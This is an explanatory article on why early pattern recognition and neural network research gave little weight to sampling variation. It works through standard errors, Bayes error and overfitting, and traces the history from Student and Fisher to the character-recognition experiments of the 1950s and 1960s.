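# Statistical inference and pattern recognition: why early machine learning paid little attention to sampling variation

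## What are sampling variation, statistical inference and Bayes error?

Statistical inference means drawing conclusions from a sample about a population, or about the process behind the data, and stating how uncertain each conclusion is. Pattern recognition means assigning inputs such as images or sounds to classes, usually by a rule that a computer has learned from labelled examples. Both rely on a limited number of observations, so both are subject to sampling variation, meaning differences in results from one sample to another. Statisticians made this their central problem, but many early researchers in pattern recognition and neural networks paid it little attention.

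In an August 2012 interview published as *A Conversation with Jerry Friedman* (Fisher, 2015), the statistician Jerome Friedman recalled people in neural networks and machine learning who did not worry much about how valid their results were: "whatever they found they assumed was reality". He explained this by the problems they worked on, which had little inherent noise. The Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any rule could reach with the given inputs, was "really very close to zero if not zero", and the hard part was finding the complicated rule that reached it. Statisticians came from fields with small data sets and weak signals, where researchers could often ask only whether there was a signal at all.

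Friedman gave the example of telling a chair from a table. He argued that because the brain can do this every time, some algorithm must be able to as well. The Bayes error of the problem is therefore zero, even if nobody can yet write the algorithm.

Friedman had experience in both fields. He trained as a particle physicist, took up pattern recognition in the early 1970s at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, joined Stanford's statistics department in 1981, and began attending NIPS, a leading neural network conference, in the early 1990s. His collaborator Leo Breiman made a related distinction in 2001 between two "cultures" of modelling. But Friedman's account is one statistician's recollection, some twenty years after the NIPS conversations, of people he did not name, and it needs checking against what those researchers wrote and did. It also doesn't separate the size of a sample from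 the amount of noise in it, which can vary independently.

### Samples and standard errors

Efron and Hastie, in *Computer Age Statistical Inference*, introduce inference with the most familiar calculation in statistics, the average. Computing the average is the algorithm. Asking how accurate it is, given that another sample would have produced another average, is the inference. The usual answer is the standard error, the typical size of the sampling variation in an estimate. For n numbers x₁, …, xₙ with average x̄, statisticians estimate it as

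se = √[ Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (n(n − 1)) ]

The standard error depends only on the spread of the observations and how many there are. It is larger when the observations are widely scattered, and quadrupling the sample size roughly halves it.

A medical example from the same book shows the risk of treating a finding in a sample as reality. Researchers measured the activity of 7,128 genes in 72 leukemia patients, 47 with one form of the disease and 25 with another. Gene 136 averaged 0.752 in the first group and 0.950 in the second, a gap of 3.01 standard errors. If the gene behaved alike in both diseases, chance would produce a gap that large in only about 0.36% of samples. That would be strong evidence if only one gene had been tested, but with thousands of candidates, some will stand out by luck. On this measure, 400 other genes scored even higher than gene 136. The scores also spread more widely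 than standard theory implies. After allowing for both problems, Efron and Hastie set the threshold at 6.16 standard errors, which excludes gene 136 and leaves only 47 genes.

There is no sampling variation when the data cover the whole population. *Estimation of confidence intervals for decompositions and other complex demographic estimators* gives the example of a demographer who has the records of every birth and every resident in California in 2009, and so can compute that year's birth rate without a standard error. *Confidence intervals*, an explanation for doctors, stresses that calculating a standard error assumes an ideally random sample and no source of deviation except chance. A badly chosen sample can therefore mislead even if its standard error is tiny.

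### How pattern recognition keeps score

Researchers in pattern recognition usually divide their labelled examples into a training set, which they use to fit the rule, and a test set, which they keep out of the fitting. They want to know the generalization error, which is the fitted rule's error rate on new cases from the same source, and they estimate it by the share of test cases the rule gets wrong.

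The pattern recognition blog 37steps describes how heavily the field relies on the error rate. Teachers use it to judge students, researchers to compare procedures, and organisers to run competitions. Hardly anyone argues that a classifier with more mistakes is better because its mistakes are less stupid. A statistician studying gene 136 wants to know whether a difference is real and has no known answer to check against, whereas a researcher with a test set of handwritten digits has the correct labels and may be tempted to read off the score and stop there.

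### The lowest error any rule can reach

Suppose there are two classes, 0 and 1, and write η(x) for the probability that a case with inputs x belongs to class 1. The best anyone can do with such a case is to name the likelier class, and that answer is wrong with probability η(x) or 1 − η(x), whichever is smaller. Averaging over all the inputs X that turn up gives the Bayes error:

R* = E[min(η(X), 1 − η(X))]

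The formula appears in this form in *Rates of Convergence for Nearest Neighbor Classification* (2014), but the idea is much older. In *Nearest neighbor pattern classification* (1967), Cover and Hart defined the Bayes probability of error as the lowest probability of error that any decision rule can achieve, including rules that take full account of the underlying probabilities.

If 70% of patients of a certain type relapse, then η(x) = 0.7 for them, and the best prediction, "relapse", is wrong for 30%. Even a doctor who had seen a million such patients would do no better. Almost everyone who writes a clear 7 means a seven, so for that shape η(x) for the class "seven" is close to 1 and the error of the best answer is close to 0. *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008) gives the example of guessing a person's sex from height alone. If 60% of people who are 1.70 metres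 tall are men, any rule will be wrong for at least 40% of people of that height.

η(x) can fall between 0 and 1 for two reasons. The classes may overlap, as they do with height, or people may record the wrong label, as happens when they sort e-mail into spam and non-spam by hand. Label noise here covers both cases, since in each the same input can carry different labels. Wrong labels create Bayes error even for chairs and tables, which a perfect recogniser can always tell apart. If clerks mislabel one photograph in a hundred at random, that recogniser will still disagree with the recorded labels 1% of the time, and the Bayes error measured against those labels is 1%.

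For numerical outcomes, statisticians more often use the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the variance in the outcome that the inputs can explain divided by the variance they cannot. If age explains 20% of the variance in some measure of health and leaves 80% unexplained, the ratio is 0.25.

Both quantities depend on what was measured, so neither is a fixed property of the thing under study. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) illustrates this with two classes that overlap when plotted on one feature but separate completely when a second is added. The noise was irreducible only for someone who had just the first feature. Similarly, a blood test might split the patients in the relapse example into some who almost always relapse and some who almost never do. Extra features cannot raise the overall Bayes error, since a rule can ignore them, but they can make particular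 cases less certain. In an example from *JUCAL* (2026), the first few facts about a property make a sale look almost impossible, and learning that it is a Park Avenue penthouse moves the probability closer to one half.

This dependence limits Friedman's argument from the brain. If a person can sort chairs from tables without error, some rule achieves zero error *on what the person sees*. But if a machine receives a small, blurred scan of the same scene, its problem is different and may have a higher Bayes error.

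The argument from human performance is still useful because the Bayes error is hard to compute directly. The calculation requires the true class probabilities, which researchers rarely have for real problems, as *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* (2025) notes. They have to estimate the Bayes error instead, and the estimates can be clearly wrong. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) includes a case in which an earlier method's estimate was higher than the test error of an existing image classifier. No rule can have a lower error rate than the true Bayes error, so the estimate was almost certainly too high. A person's error rate on the same inputs at least gives an upper bound on the Bayes error, which must therefore be low if the person makes few mistakes.

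### Three sources of error

Noise in the outcome is one of three things that affect a measured error rate. The example of an imaginary clinic helps to distinguish it from the other two.

Half of the clinic's patients are type A, and 70% of them relapse. The other half are type B, and 10% of them relapse. The clinic records only the patient's type. The best rule predicts relapse for type A and no relapse for type B. It is wrong for 30% of type A patients and 10% of type B patients, or 20% of all patients. This 20% error rate is the Bayes error. Data from more patients will not lower it, though better measurements might.

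The clinic does not know these percentages, so it has to learn a rule from past patients, such as predicting the majority outcome for each type. Suppose its records contain only five patients of type A. The binomial probability that three or more of them did not relapse is about 16%. If that happens, the clinic learns to predict "no relapse" for type A, and its overall error rises from 20% to 40%, provided it learns the right prediction for type B. The additional 20 points are estimation error, the part of a rule's error that results from learning it from a finite sample. More training data does reduce this error. With 25 patients of type A, the chance of a misleading majority falls below 2%.

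von Luxburg and Schölkopf place one more term beside estimation error. Approximation error arises when the procedure can choose only among rules that are too simple to include the best one. It plays no part in the clinic, where only four rules are possible and all four are available.

Finally, the clinic tests its rule on 100 new patients to see how well it works. Suppose the rule is the best possible, with a true error rate of 20%. The measured rate will still vary from one set of 100 patients to the next, with a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100), or 4 percentage points, so a measured rate of 14% or 26% would not be unusual. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls the error of a fixed classifier on unseen data an unbiased estimate of its error in the population, which means that it is right on average over many possible test sets. A larger test set reduces the measurement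 error but does not make the rule more accurate.

The clearly written digit is easier on all three counts, which so far supports Friedman. Its Bayes error is near zero. The labels in a small training set are rarely misleading, because every seven of that shape is labelled "seven", so one example is as informative as five. The measured error rate also varies less in absolute terms. If a rule misclassifies 1% of digits, its error rate measured on 10,000 of them has a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points.

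### Overfitting, and what low noise leaves unsolved

Friedman also remembered trying to explain to machine learning researchers that fitting the training data as closely as possible does not necessarily give the best predictions. The danger is overfitting, which means fitting chance patterns in the training set in a way that raises the error on new cases.

von Luxburg and Schölkopf have a small example. Inputs are points spread evenly between 0 and 1. Wherever a point lies, its label is +1 with probability 90% and −1 otherwise. The best rule always answers +1 and errs 10% of the time. Compare the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each new point the label of the closest training point. It makes no errors on the training set, since each training point is its own closest neighbour. Fitting every training example exactly in this way, wrong labels included, is called interpolation. On a new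 point the rule errs if the neighbour carries the rare label and the new point does not, or the other way round:

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

The rule that made no errors in training misclassifies about 18% of new cases, nearly twice the minimum, and collecting more points does not reduce this error. Taking a majority vote among the 100 nearest points brings the error close to 10%, because −1 labels will almost never be the majority among 100 neighbours.

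In the same calculation, the penalty for memorising shrinks as the noise rate falls. With 1% of labels flipped, the nearest-neighbour rule errs on just under 2% of new cases, while the lowest possible error rate is 1%. With no labels flipped, it makes no errors. This supports Friedman's concession that in problems without noise, fitting the training data as well as possible "is the right strategy".

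Sampling variation can still cause errors when the Bayes error is zero. Suppose points above 0.5 always belong to class 1 and points below it always belong to class 0, so there is no noise and the Bayes error is zero. One researcher draws training points at 0.2 and 0.9. The nearest-neighbour rule then switches class halfway between them, at 0.55, and errs on the 5% of cases between 0.5 and 0.55. Another researcher draws 0.1 and 0.7, gets a switch at 0.4, and errs on 10%. Both rules fit their training data perfectly, and their errors differ only because the samples did. Every training label is correct when the Bayes error is zero, but researchers still have to infer the classes of cases between the training points, where most new cases lie if examples are few or inputs are complicated.

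## Why did statisticians put noise and small samples first?

Much of the theory of small samples began at the Guinness brewery in Dublin. William Sealy Gosset, a chemist who joined Guinness in 1899, had to draw conclusions from short series of experiments on variable, temperature-sensitive materials. *On Student's 1908 Article "The Probable Error of a Mean"* (Zabell, 2008) quotes a 1939 appreciation of Gosset, according to which it was "no accident" that such work led him to the problem of small samples. Guinness let him publish only under a pseudonym, so his best-known papers carry the name "Student".

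### Student's short series

To judge how far a sample mean might lie from the population mean, statisticians of the time calculated its standard error from s, the standard deviation of the sample, and consulted tables of the normal curve. This works with hundreds of observations, but with five or ten, s is an unreliable estimate of the population's standard deviation. If the few observations happen to be close together, s is too small and the mean looks more accurate than it is. Enough repetitions of the experiment would make s reliable, but Student, in *The Probable Error of a Mean* (1908), pointed out that researchers could not repeat some chemical, many biological and most agricultural experiments often enough. He described such work as still "almost outside the range of statistical inquiry".

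Student worked out how the ratio

z = (x̄ − μ) / s

varies from one sample to the next, where μ is the population mean. (Researchers now use t = z√(n − 1), a form that R. A. Fisher introduced.) If the population is normal, the distribution of z depends only on n, so a researcher doesn't need to know beforehand how variable the population is. It also has longer tails than the normal curve. With ten observations, the normal curve gives odds of about 7,000 to 1 that the population mean is no more than 1.3 sample standard deviations above the sample mean. The real odds are about 550 to 1. With four observations, Student's table puts them at only about 17 to 1.

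His proof had gaps, but he also checked the result by experiment. He wrote the heights and finger lengths of 3,000 criminals on cards, shuffled them, and drew 750 samples of four. The values of z in those samples closely matched his curve.

One of Student's examples was a trial of two sleeping drugs on ten patients. The first drug added 0.75 hours of sleep on average, with a standard deviation of 1.70 hours. Student put the odds that it worked at about 8 to 1, and wrote that he would not be surprised if further experiments reversed the result. The second drug added an average of 1.58 hours more than the first, and this difference varied less from patient to patient than the first drug's effect, so the odds that the second was better came to about 666 to 1. These odds are less exact than they look because, as Zabell notes, each patient's figure was an average of between three and six measurements,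 so the figures did not share the single standard deviation that his calculation required.

### Fisher's field trials

Gosset later recalled that before Ronald Aylmer Fisher "no one paid the slightest attention to the paper". Fisher sent him a rigorous proof in 1912, and by 1922 had found that the same distribution applied to regression coefficients and the difference between two means. In 1919 Fisher joined Rothamsted, an English agricultural research station whose director wanted to know if its old records could yield more information.

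Speed (1990), in *Introduction to "The Arrangement of Field Experiments" by R.A. Fisher*, describes the example Fisher used in 1926 to explain significance tests to farmers. An acre with manure yields 10% more than a similar acre without it. The manure might be the cause, or that acre might have better soil. Fisher proposed taking a difference seriously if chance alone would produce a larger one only once in twenty trials, the 5% level. Finding that threshold directly would require comparing the two acres under identical treatment for about 500 years, but with Student's distribution, ten years of records are enough. If those records give a standard error of 3%, the threshold is about 2.23 standard errors, or 6.7%, which the 10% gain exceeds.

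The 5% level was close to existing practice. Student had written that for most purposes people would count a result as significant at three times its "probable error". A probable error is about 0.6745 standard errors, according to the textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, so the older threshold was about two standard errors. Fisher's is 1.96 when samples are large.

Fisher then removed the need for the ten years of records. If the experimenter gives each treatment to several plots, the differences between plots with the same treatment show how much yields vary by accident. But this works only if chance decides which plot gets which treatment. If all the manured plots lie at the fertile end of the field, the comparison contains an error that the differences among them do not reveal. If the experimenter assigns treatments by lot and the manure has no effect, the difference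 between manured and unmanured plots arises by chance, as do the differences within each group. In *The arrangement of field experiments* (1926), Fisher explained that experimenters had confused two aims, making a comparison more precise and getting a valid estimate of its error. Replication helps with both, but the estimate is valid only if the treatments are also randomised.

Student never accepted that randomisation justified giving up regular layouts, which often gave more precise comparisons. Speed thinks he was right about the most disputed layout. Speed also points out that yields often vary much more between years and between places than between plots in one field, so the standard error from a single trial can leave out most of the uncertainty that matters to a farmer.

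Large effects could be detected with little help from statistical methods. On Rothamsted's Broadbalk field, where a wheat experiment had run since 1843 with one plot per treatment, a fully manured plot yielded about three times as much as an unmanured one. Fisher's methods were for detecting gains of about 10%, which differences in soil alone could easily produce.

His early tests also assumed normal populations, and the statistician Egon Pearson criticised him for this in 1929. In 1935 Fisher showed how to drop the assumption, using Charles Darwin's measurements of 15 pairs of plants, one of each pair cross-fertilised and the other self-fertilised. If the type of fertilisation made no difference, each of the 15 differences in height could equally well have had the opposite sign. That gives 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible results, and 1,726 of them, or 5.27%, are at least as extreme as Darwin's. Student's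 distribution gives 4.97%, which is close but on the other side of the 5% threshold.

### A trial with forty patients

Suppose researchers give a new drug to 20 patients and a placebo to another 20, choosing by lot. Twelve recover on the drug and eight on the placebo, or 60% against 40%. The standard error of the difference is

se = √(0.6 × 0.4 / 20 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 20) ≈ 0.155

or 15.5 percentage points. The observed difference of 20 points is only 1.3 standard errors.

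Fisher's randomisation argument starts by supposing that the drug does nothing. The same 20 people would then have recovered whichever group they were in, and random assignment happened to put 12 of them in one group and 8 in the other. Of all the ways to split the 40 patients into two groups of 20, about 34% divide the recoveries at least that unevenly. So the result is equally weak evidence that the drug works and that it doesn't.

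Forty patients are too few here because many people recover without the drug and many fail to recover with it. The same number would be plenty if the treatment decided the outcome. If all 20 patients on the drug had recovered and none of the others had, the same calculation would give a probability of about 1 in 69 billion.

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, in papers from 1928 onwards, asked how often a test would mislead people who used it repeatedly. They distinguished the error of declaring an effect when there is none from the error of missing an effect that exists. Fisher's 5% level limits how often the first error occurs. The frequency of the second depends on the size of the effect and of the sample. Suppose the drug raises the recovery rate from 40% to 60%. A trial with 20 patients in each group would reach the 5% level only about one time in five. To have an 80% chance, researchers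 would need nearly 100 patients in each group. Abraham Wald later extended this approach into a general theory of decisions, which engineers took up.

In the 1930s Neyman added the confidence interval, a range calculated so that, over many samples, 95% of such ranges contain the true value. For the drug, the interval is the observed difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or −10 to +50 percentage points. Helland, Hjort and Taraldsen (2026), in *Philosophical Foundations of Statistics*, compare this kind of inference to using a measuring instrument and stating its properties. The 95% is a property of the procedure, not the probability that this particular range contains the true value.

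### Is there a signal at all?

Friedman was describing data like these when he said that researchers could often ask only whether there was a signal. In the same interview with N. I. Fisher, he called hypothesis testing a huge intellectual triumph, but one suited to a certain kind of data. With more data and less noise, researchers could also ask which variables mattered and how they worked together. The drug trial fits his description. A confidence interval does indicate the size of the effect, but the trial's interval runs from moderate harm to an enormous benefit.

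Friedman's account of how data shaped the discipline needs a small correction, because statisticians also arranged for data that their methods could handle. In a comment published with *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001), Bradley Efron admitted that the classical theory needs "a modestly high ratio of signal to noise", and enough observations for each unknown quantity, to have much hope of success. He wrote that good experimental design amounts to enforcing such conditions, so that nobody has to estimate 50 parameters from 100 data points. Fisher enforced them by replicating his plots.

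### A surface seen through noise

Once there is a signal, the usual aim is to find its shape. Efron (2020), in *Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution*, writes the traditional model as

y = s(x, β) + ε

Here x stands for the inputs, y for the outcome and ε for the noise. The function s gives the average outcome for each combination of inputs, and β stands for the unknown numbers that fix its shape. Efron calls s a surface. It is the scientific truth that the statistician wants, and the observations are scattered around it. He illustrates this with Newton's second law. He first draws the law as a smooth surface, on which acceleration equals force divided by mass, and then draws the kind of noisy data an experimenter might have had to recover it from.

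His real example is much noisier. In a study of cholostyramine, a drug that lowers cholesterol, 164 men took anything from none to all of the intended dose. Efron plots each man's fall in cholesterol against the share of the dose he took, adjusted to a standard scale, and fits a cubic curve by least squares:

s(x, β) = β₀ + β₁x + β₂x² + β₃x³

He draws bars one standard error above and below the curve at 11 points, to show how inaccurate it might be as an estimate of the true curve. Only β₀ and β₁ differ significantly from zero. The data therefore show that cholesterol fell more in men who took more of the drug, but not that the relationship is curved.

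The curve explains about 48% of the variance in the outcome, a signal-to-noise ratio of roughly 0.9. Even a doctor who knew the true curve would often be far off when predicting a single man's result. For Efron's statistician this is secondary, because the purpose was to learn how the average response changes with the dose.

Efron also shows that the choice of estimator matters less for prediction than for estimation. With 25 observations from a normal population, the sample median's expected squared error as an estimate of the mean is 57% larger than the sample average's. As a prediction of one new observation, the median's expected squared error is only 2% larger, because most of the error comes from the new observation itself, which neither method can foresee. These percentages are the same however noisy the population is. People who judge their methods by predictions therefore have less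 reason to worry about the accuracy of their estimates, whatever the noise, and Friedman's explanation leaves this out.

### Fisher's irises

Statisticians classified things too. Fisher (1936), in *The use of multiple measurements in taxonomic problems*, used four measurements, the length and width of the sepals and petals, on 50 flowers from each of three species of iris. He looked for the weighted sum of the four that best separates two species, by making the difference between their means as large as possible relative to the standard deviation within a species. For two species with mean measurements x̄₁ and x̄₂, the best weights are proportional to

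W⁻¹(x̄₁ − x̄₂)

where the matrix W records how the measurements vary, and vary together, within a species. A measurement gets a large weight if it differs a lot between the species and little within them, with an allowance for overlap with the other measurements. Petal length, for example, averaged 1.46 cm in *Iris setosa* and 4.26 cm in *Iris versicolor*. Fisher (1938), in *The Statistical Utilization of Multiple Measurements*, listed other classes that such a function could separate, among them the two sexes, and plants with more or less desirable offspring.

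Statisticians came to treat this as a problem of estimating distributions. They assume that each class follows a normal distribution, estimate its mean and spread from the sample, and derive the rule from the estimates. But Mardia (2023), in *Fisher's Pioneering work on Discriminant Analysis and its Impact on AI*, notes that Fisher himself posed the problem without any assumption about distributions, and assumed normality only to calculate the error rate and to test a genetic hypothesis. Under that hypothesis, the average *versicolor* should lie between the other two species, twice as far from *setosa* as from *virginica*.

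The irises don't fit neatly into Friedman's account, because the classification problem had very little noise. In Mardia's reanalysis, Fisher's discriminant misclassifies only 2 of the 150 flowers using all four measurements, although that count is probably a little too low because it comes from the same flowers that determined the weights. With the two sepal measurements alone, Fisher's method gets 33 wrong. A researcher who cared only about sorting flowers could have stopped once the four measurements gave a low error rate. Fisher went on to significance tests because he also wanted to know how the species were related, which required reasoning from the 150 flowers to the populations they came from.

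## How did early pattern recognition and neural network research treat its samples?

In the 1950s engineers in the United States began building machines to sort letters and digits. Optical character recognition, the reading of printed or handwritten characters by machine, became the standard problem of pattern recognition and remained so through the 1960s. It is a good test of Friedman's explanation that low noise made researchers careless about samples, because people recognise most letters almost without error.

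### Telling A from O

Mendon-Plasek (2020), in *Mechanized Significance and Machine Learning*, starts with two 1955 papers by Oliver Selfridge and Gerald Dinneen of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. They wanted a program that could tell a printed A from a printed O. They chose letters because straight lines seemed too simple and faces too complicated. They turned each letter into a grid of 90 × 90 black or white cells. An averaging operation removed isolated specks, and an "edging" operation kept only black cells whose surroundings were lopsided enough, which brought out corners and edges. After a sequence of such operations, the program counted the remaining blobs. Selfridge and Dinneen searched by trial and error for sequences whose results differed between A's and O's. Blob counts could not have separated every pair of letters, since a C and a U give the same count.

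Selfridge and Dinneen wanted their program to recognise A's and O's unlike any they had foreseen, which is the ability that generalization error measures. They showed much less interest in which letters they happened to have collected. Mendon-Plasek grants that they may look "woefully unconcerned" about the peculiarities of their training data, but thinks they had a reason. Selfridge believed that people learn what is significant from experience alone, so he saw nothing wrong with a machine that depended heavily on its examples. The two men also did this work in lunch hours and after hours, to study how a reading machine might function rather than to build an efficient one, and a standard error would have been of little use for that purpose.

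### Chow's decision rule

Two years later C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, described character recognition as a problem in statistical inference. The machine has to test several hypotheses at once, one for each character. Chow took the method from Wald's theory of decisions. Let Pⱼ be how often character j occurs, and let fⱼ(x) be the probability that printing and scanning turn character j into the measurements x. Let Lᵢⱼ be the loss from giving answer i when the character is really j. The machine should then give the answer i with the smallest value of

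Σⱼ Lᵢⱼ Pⱼ fⱼ(x)

Chow used losses because some mistakes are worse than others. Reading a four as an asterisk may do less harm than reading it as a nine, presumably because someone will notice an asterisk in a column of figures. The machine may also reject a character instead of classifying it. Suppose a smudged digit is a four with probability 0.7 and a nine with probability 0.3, and that the loss is 10 for a wrong digit and 1 for passing the digit to a clerk. Classifying the digit as a four has an expected loss of 3, so the machine should pass it to the clerk. If the probability of a four were 0.95, the expected loss would be 0.5, and the machine should classify it as a four.

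When every mistake carries the same loss and the machine must always answer, the smallest possible expected loss is the Bayes error. Chow could therefore calculate the best performance that any machine could reach, and how it would deteriorate as the print got worse. His work is evidence that the field did not ignore noise, but the calculation takes the probabilities fⱼ(x) as given, and someone has to estimate them from samples. A grid of 12 × 12 black or white cells has 2¹⁴⁴ possible images, far too many to count how often each occurs. Mendon-Plasek calls obtaining such distributions for actual machines "a formidable challenge". Chow's theory left the sampling variation in these estimates for later. In 1962 Norman Abramson and David Braverman took up this estimation problem, and described learning in pattern recognition as the estimation of the patterns' statistical characteristics from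 earlier observations.

### The perceptron

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, an early neural network, in 1958. In its simplest form, it multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, and outputs +1 or −1 according to the sign of the total. Training changes the weights only after a mistake, adding the inputs to the weights if the correct output was +1 and subtracting them if it was −1.

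Rosenblatt's convergence theorem states that this procedure stops making mistakes on its training examples after a finite number of corrections, provided that some set of weights classifies them all correctly. Albert Novikoff's 1962 version also gives the number. Write each example as a vector x of length at most R, with label y = +1 or −1. Suppose there is a vector u of length 1 for which y(u·x) is at least γ > 0 on every example. The distance γ is the margin by which u separates the classes. Start with weights w = 0 and consider what M mistakes do:

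- Each correction adds yx to w, which raises w·u by at least γ. After M mistakes, w·u is at least Mγ.
- The procedure corrects w only when y(w·x) is zero or negative, so each correction raises the squared length of w by at most R². After M mistakes, the length of w is at most R√M.

Since w·u cannot exceed the length of w, Mγ ≤ R√M, and therefore

M ≤ (R/γ)²

The proof fails without perfect separation. If two identical images carry different labels, no weights can classify both correctly, and the corrections never end. The assumption is also stronger than a Bayes error of zero. Suppose one class contains the points whose two coordinates have the same sign, and the other class contains the rest. This problem has no noise, but no straight line separates the classes.

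The perceptron convergence theorem concerns the training examples and does not by itself give an error rate for new ones. Rosenblatt's 1958 paper distinguished the probability of a correct response to an image the perceptron had been trained on from the probability for a new image of the same class. He calculated both as averages over many perceptrons with randomly chosen connections, so his theory included chance variation, though much of it came from those connections.

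### Random pairs of photocells

In *Pattern Recognition and Reading by Machine*, Bledsoe and Browning (1959) simulated on a computer a machine from the Sandia Corporation in Albuquerque that used the same kind of randomness. The image of a character fell on a mosaic of 10 × 15 photocells, each of which registered dark or light. The computer grouped the 150 cells at random into 75 pairs, and each pair had four possible states. To learn an I, the program marked "I" on each of the 75 states that the image produced. To read an unknown character, it counted how many of the 75 states produced by the new image were marked with each letter or digit, and chose the one with the highest count.

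The method works because the shape of a letter rules out certain states. As the system learns more varied examples of an I, fewer states remain unmarked, and eventually the count no longer distinguishes an I from anything else. Bledsoe and Browning called this saturation. They could delay it by using larger groups of cells, but this required more memory.

They studied closely how accuracy depended on the number of training examples. They had five hand-printed "alphabets", each with one example of every character. When the system learned one alphabet at a time, it read 56% of characters on average with single cells and 54% with pairs. When it learned all five together, accuracy fell to 46% with single cells but rose to 68% with pairs, which were complex enough to benefit from the additional data.

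Bledsoe and Browning also tested whether the choice of random pairing affected accuracy. They read the same characters with five different pairings and reported each result, the mean and the standard deviation. Accuracy on hand-printed characters ranged from 77.2% to 80.1%, with a mean of 78.4% and a standard deviation of 1.0. On handwritten script it ranged from 27% to 35%. They admitted that the sample was rather limited, but wrote that accuracy seemed fairly insensitive to the choice of pairing.

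The five runs did measure chance variation, but not variation due to the characters, which were the same in every run. The reported results suggest that the characters mattered much more. With single cells and only one learned alphabet, accuracy ranged from 39% to 72%, presumably depending on which alphabet the system had learned.

Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky at Bell Labs then programmed the same method and tried it on characters they had collected themselves. Orr and Kang (2024) report in *AI as a Sport* that accuracy fell from the original 78.4% to 19.6%. The drop was almost 59 percentage points, while the method's published standard deviation was one point.

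Sampling variation in the strict sense cannot account for all of this. The new characters came from other people and another scanner, and their images had fewer cells. When Bledsoe later ran the method on the same characters and tuned it himself, he got about 40% right, so roughly a third of the gap came from how the experimenters had set up the method. They could not have predicted the effect of a new scanner from a standard error calculated on the original characters, just as Fisher's farmers could not learn from a single field trial how much yields varied from place to place. The argument continued in print. The *‘Highleyman’s AI’ directory*, an online collection of papers, lists 1961 contributions by Bledsoe, Highleyman and Leonard Uhr. Uhr's title begins "A Possibly Misleading Conclusion".

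### Highleyman's characters

Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, call Highleyman's collection the first machine learning benchmark, meaning a shared set of examples on which researchers compare their methods. Fifty writers each supplied one copy of every capital letter and digit, and the resulting 1,800 characters were scanned on a 12 × 12 grid and stored on punch cards. Highleyman mailed the cards to Bledsoe at Bledsoe's request. Bledsoe used 40 of the writers for training and the other 10 for testing, which may have been the first split of this kind.

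Other researchers followed, including Chow, and John Munson, Richard Duda and Peter Hart of the Stanford Research Institute (SRI). Their error rates on the letters and digits together were:

| Who or what read the characters | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Bledsoe's method | about 60% |
| Nearest-neighbour rule (SRI) | 47.5% |
| Chow's system | 41.7% |
| Perceptron-type classifier using 84 edge detectors (SRI) | 31.7% |
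| People, in an informal test (SRI) | 15.7% |

The last row shows that people misread almost one in six of these coarse images, though they read handwriting well on paper. Their error rate is only an upper limit on the Bayes error, so a better reader might have done well, but it gives no reason to believe that the Bayes error was near zero, as it would be in a problem without noise. The SRI team concluded that future images needed at least 20 × 20 cells, which would reduce the Bayes error, and that each class might need hundreds or thousands of samples, which would reduce the estimation error. Bledsoe had also blamed the small sample for his poor results, and thought that good performance might take 1,000 alphabets.

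A standard error makes these figures easier to judge. Ten test writers with 36 characters each give 360 test cases. If these were independent, each error rate would have a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, and the ten-point lead of the SRI classifier over Chow's system would probably be real. However, characters by the same person are alike. Suppose that a machine's accuracy varies between writers with a standard deviation of 15 points. The average over ten writers then has a standard error of at least 15/√10, or 4.7 points, however many characters each one writes. Some of that variation cancels when two machines are compared on the same ten writers, but all of it affects an estimate of how well a machine will read the public's handwriting.

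In *The Design and Analysis of Pattern Recognition Experiments*, the Bell Labs engineer Highleyman (1962) asked whether the share of test patterns that a machine got wrong was the best estimate of its true error rate, how good that estimate was, and how it improved with more samples. He also calculated confidence intervals for results that other researchers had published. Friedman found this check missing from machine learning.

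The second half of the paper dealt with how to divide a fixed sample between design and testing. One result was that the share for testing should never be smaller than the share for design. Bledsoe had used 40 writers for design and 10 for testing. By Highleyman's rule he should have tested on at least 25, which would have cut the 4.7 points in the example above to 3. But that would have left only 25 writers to learn from, and Bledsoe already thought that 50 were too few. With so little data, researchers could measure a machine's performance more precisely only by giving it less to learn from, which would make it perform worse.

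Few people seem to have followed Highleyman's example. He had left pattern recognition by 1963, and Hardt and Recht estimate that fewer than twenty copies of his data may ever have existed. Duda and Hart recalled in their 1973 textbook that early experiments often used very few samples, and often used the same ones to design and test the classifier, a mistake they called "testing on the training data". A nearest-neighbour rule tested this way makes no errors, so the charge of neglect is justified here.

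### Builders and theorists

Chow and Highleyman had supplied the tools by 1962, but most people who built reading machines did not use them. Mendon-Plasek describes a split between builders and theorists that lasted into the early 1970s. Laveen Kanal, an engineer who knew both groups, wrote in 1968 that builders tended to question the need for theoretical studies "in the name of practicality and simplicity". Theorists added to the split by presenting their work in what he called a "theorem-proof, theorem-proof" style. He thought theory and practice had developed independently until very recently.

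The builders' attitude made sense given what their customers wanted. Most commercial machines of the 1960s compared each character with a stored "mask" for a known typeface, and did not learn from examples. The inventor Jacob Rabinow wrote in 1968 that nobody had ever asked his company for a machine that could program itself, "not even semi-seriously". Businesses usually needed to read one typeface, or at most five or ten, and often cared more about cost than accuracy. If a machine read 99% of a customer's forms, that told the customer what they wanted to know, and the builder could check its performance on next month's forms by running them through the machine. This is close to Friedman's explanation, except that engineers and customers had made the noise low themselves by prescribing the typeface.

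The same approach worked badly with handwriting. Munson's group at SRI wanted a computer to read Fortran programs from handwritten coding sheets. They trained a classifier on three alphabets from each of 12 writers and tested it on four other writers. It read 80% of the characters correctly. Munson thought this could rise to 85%, or perhaps 90% at best, and hoped to reach 99% by using the rules of Fortran to correct misread characters.

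Four writers is a very small sample. With the same assumed standard deviation of 15 points between people, the standard error of the 80% would be 7.5 points, so the hoped-for improvement to 85% would be smaller than the likely difference between one group of four writers and another. Munson was still one of the more careful builders. He tested on new people and warned that an error rate depends on how the experimenters collected and scanned the characters and how they processed the images before classifying them.

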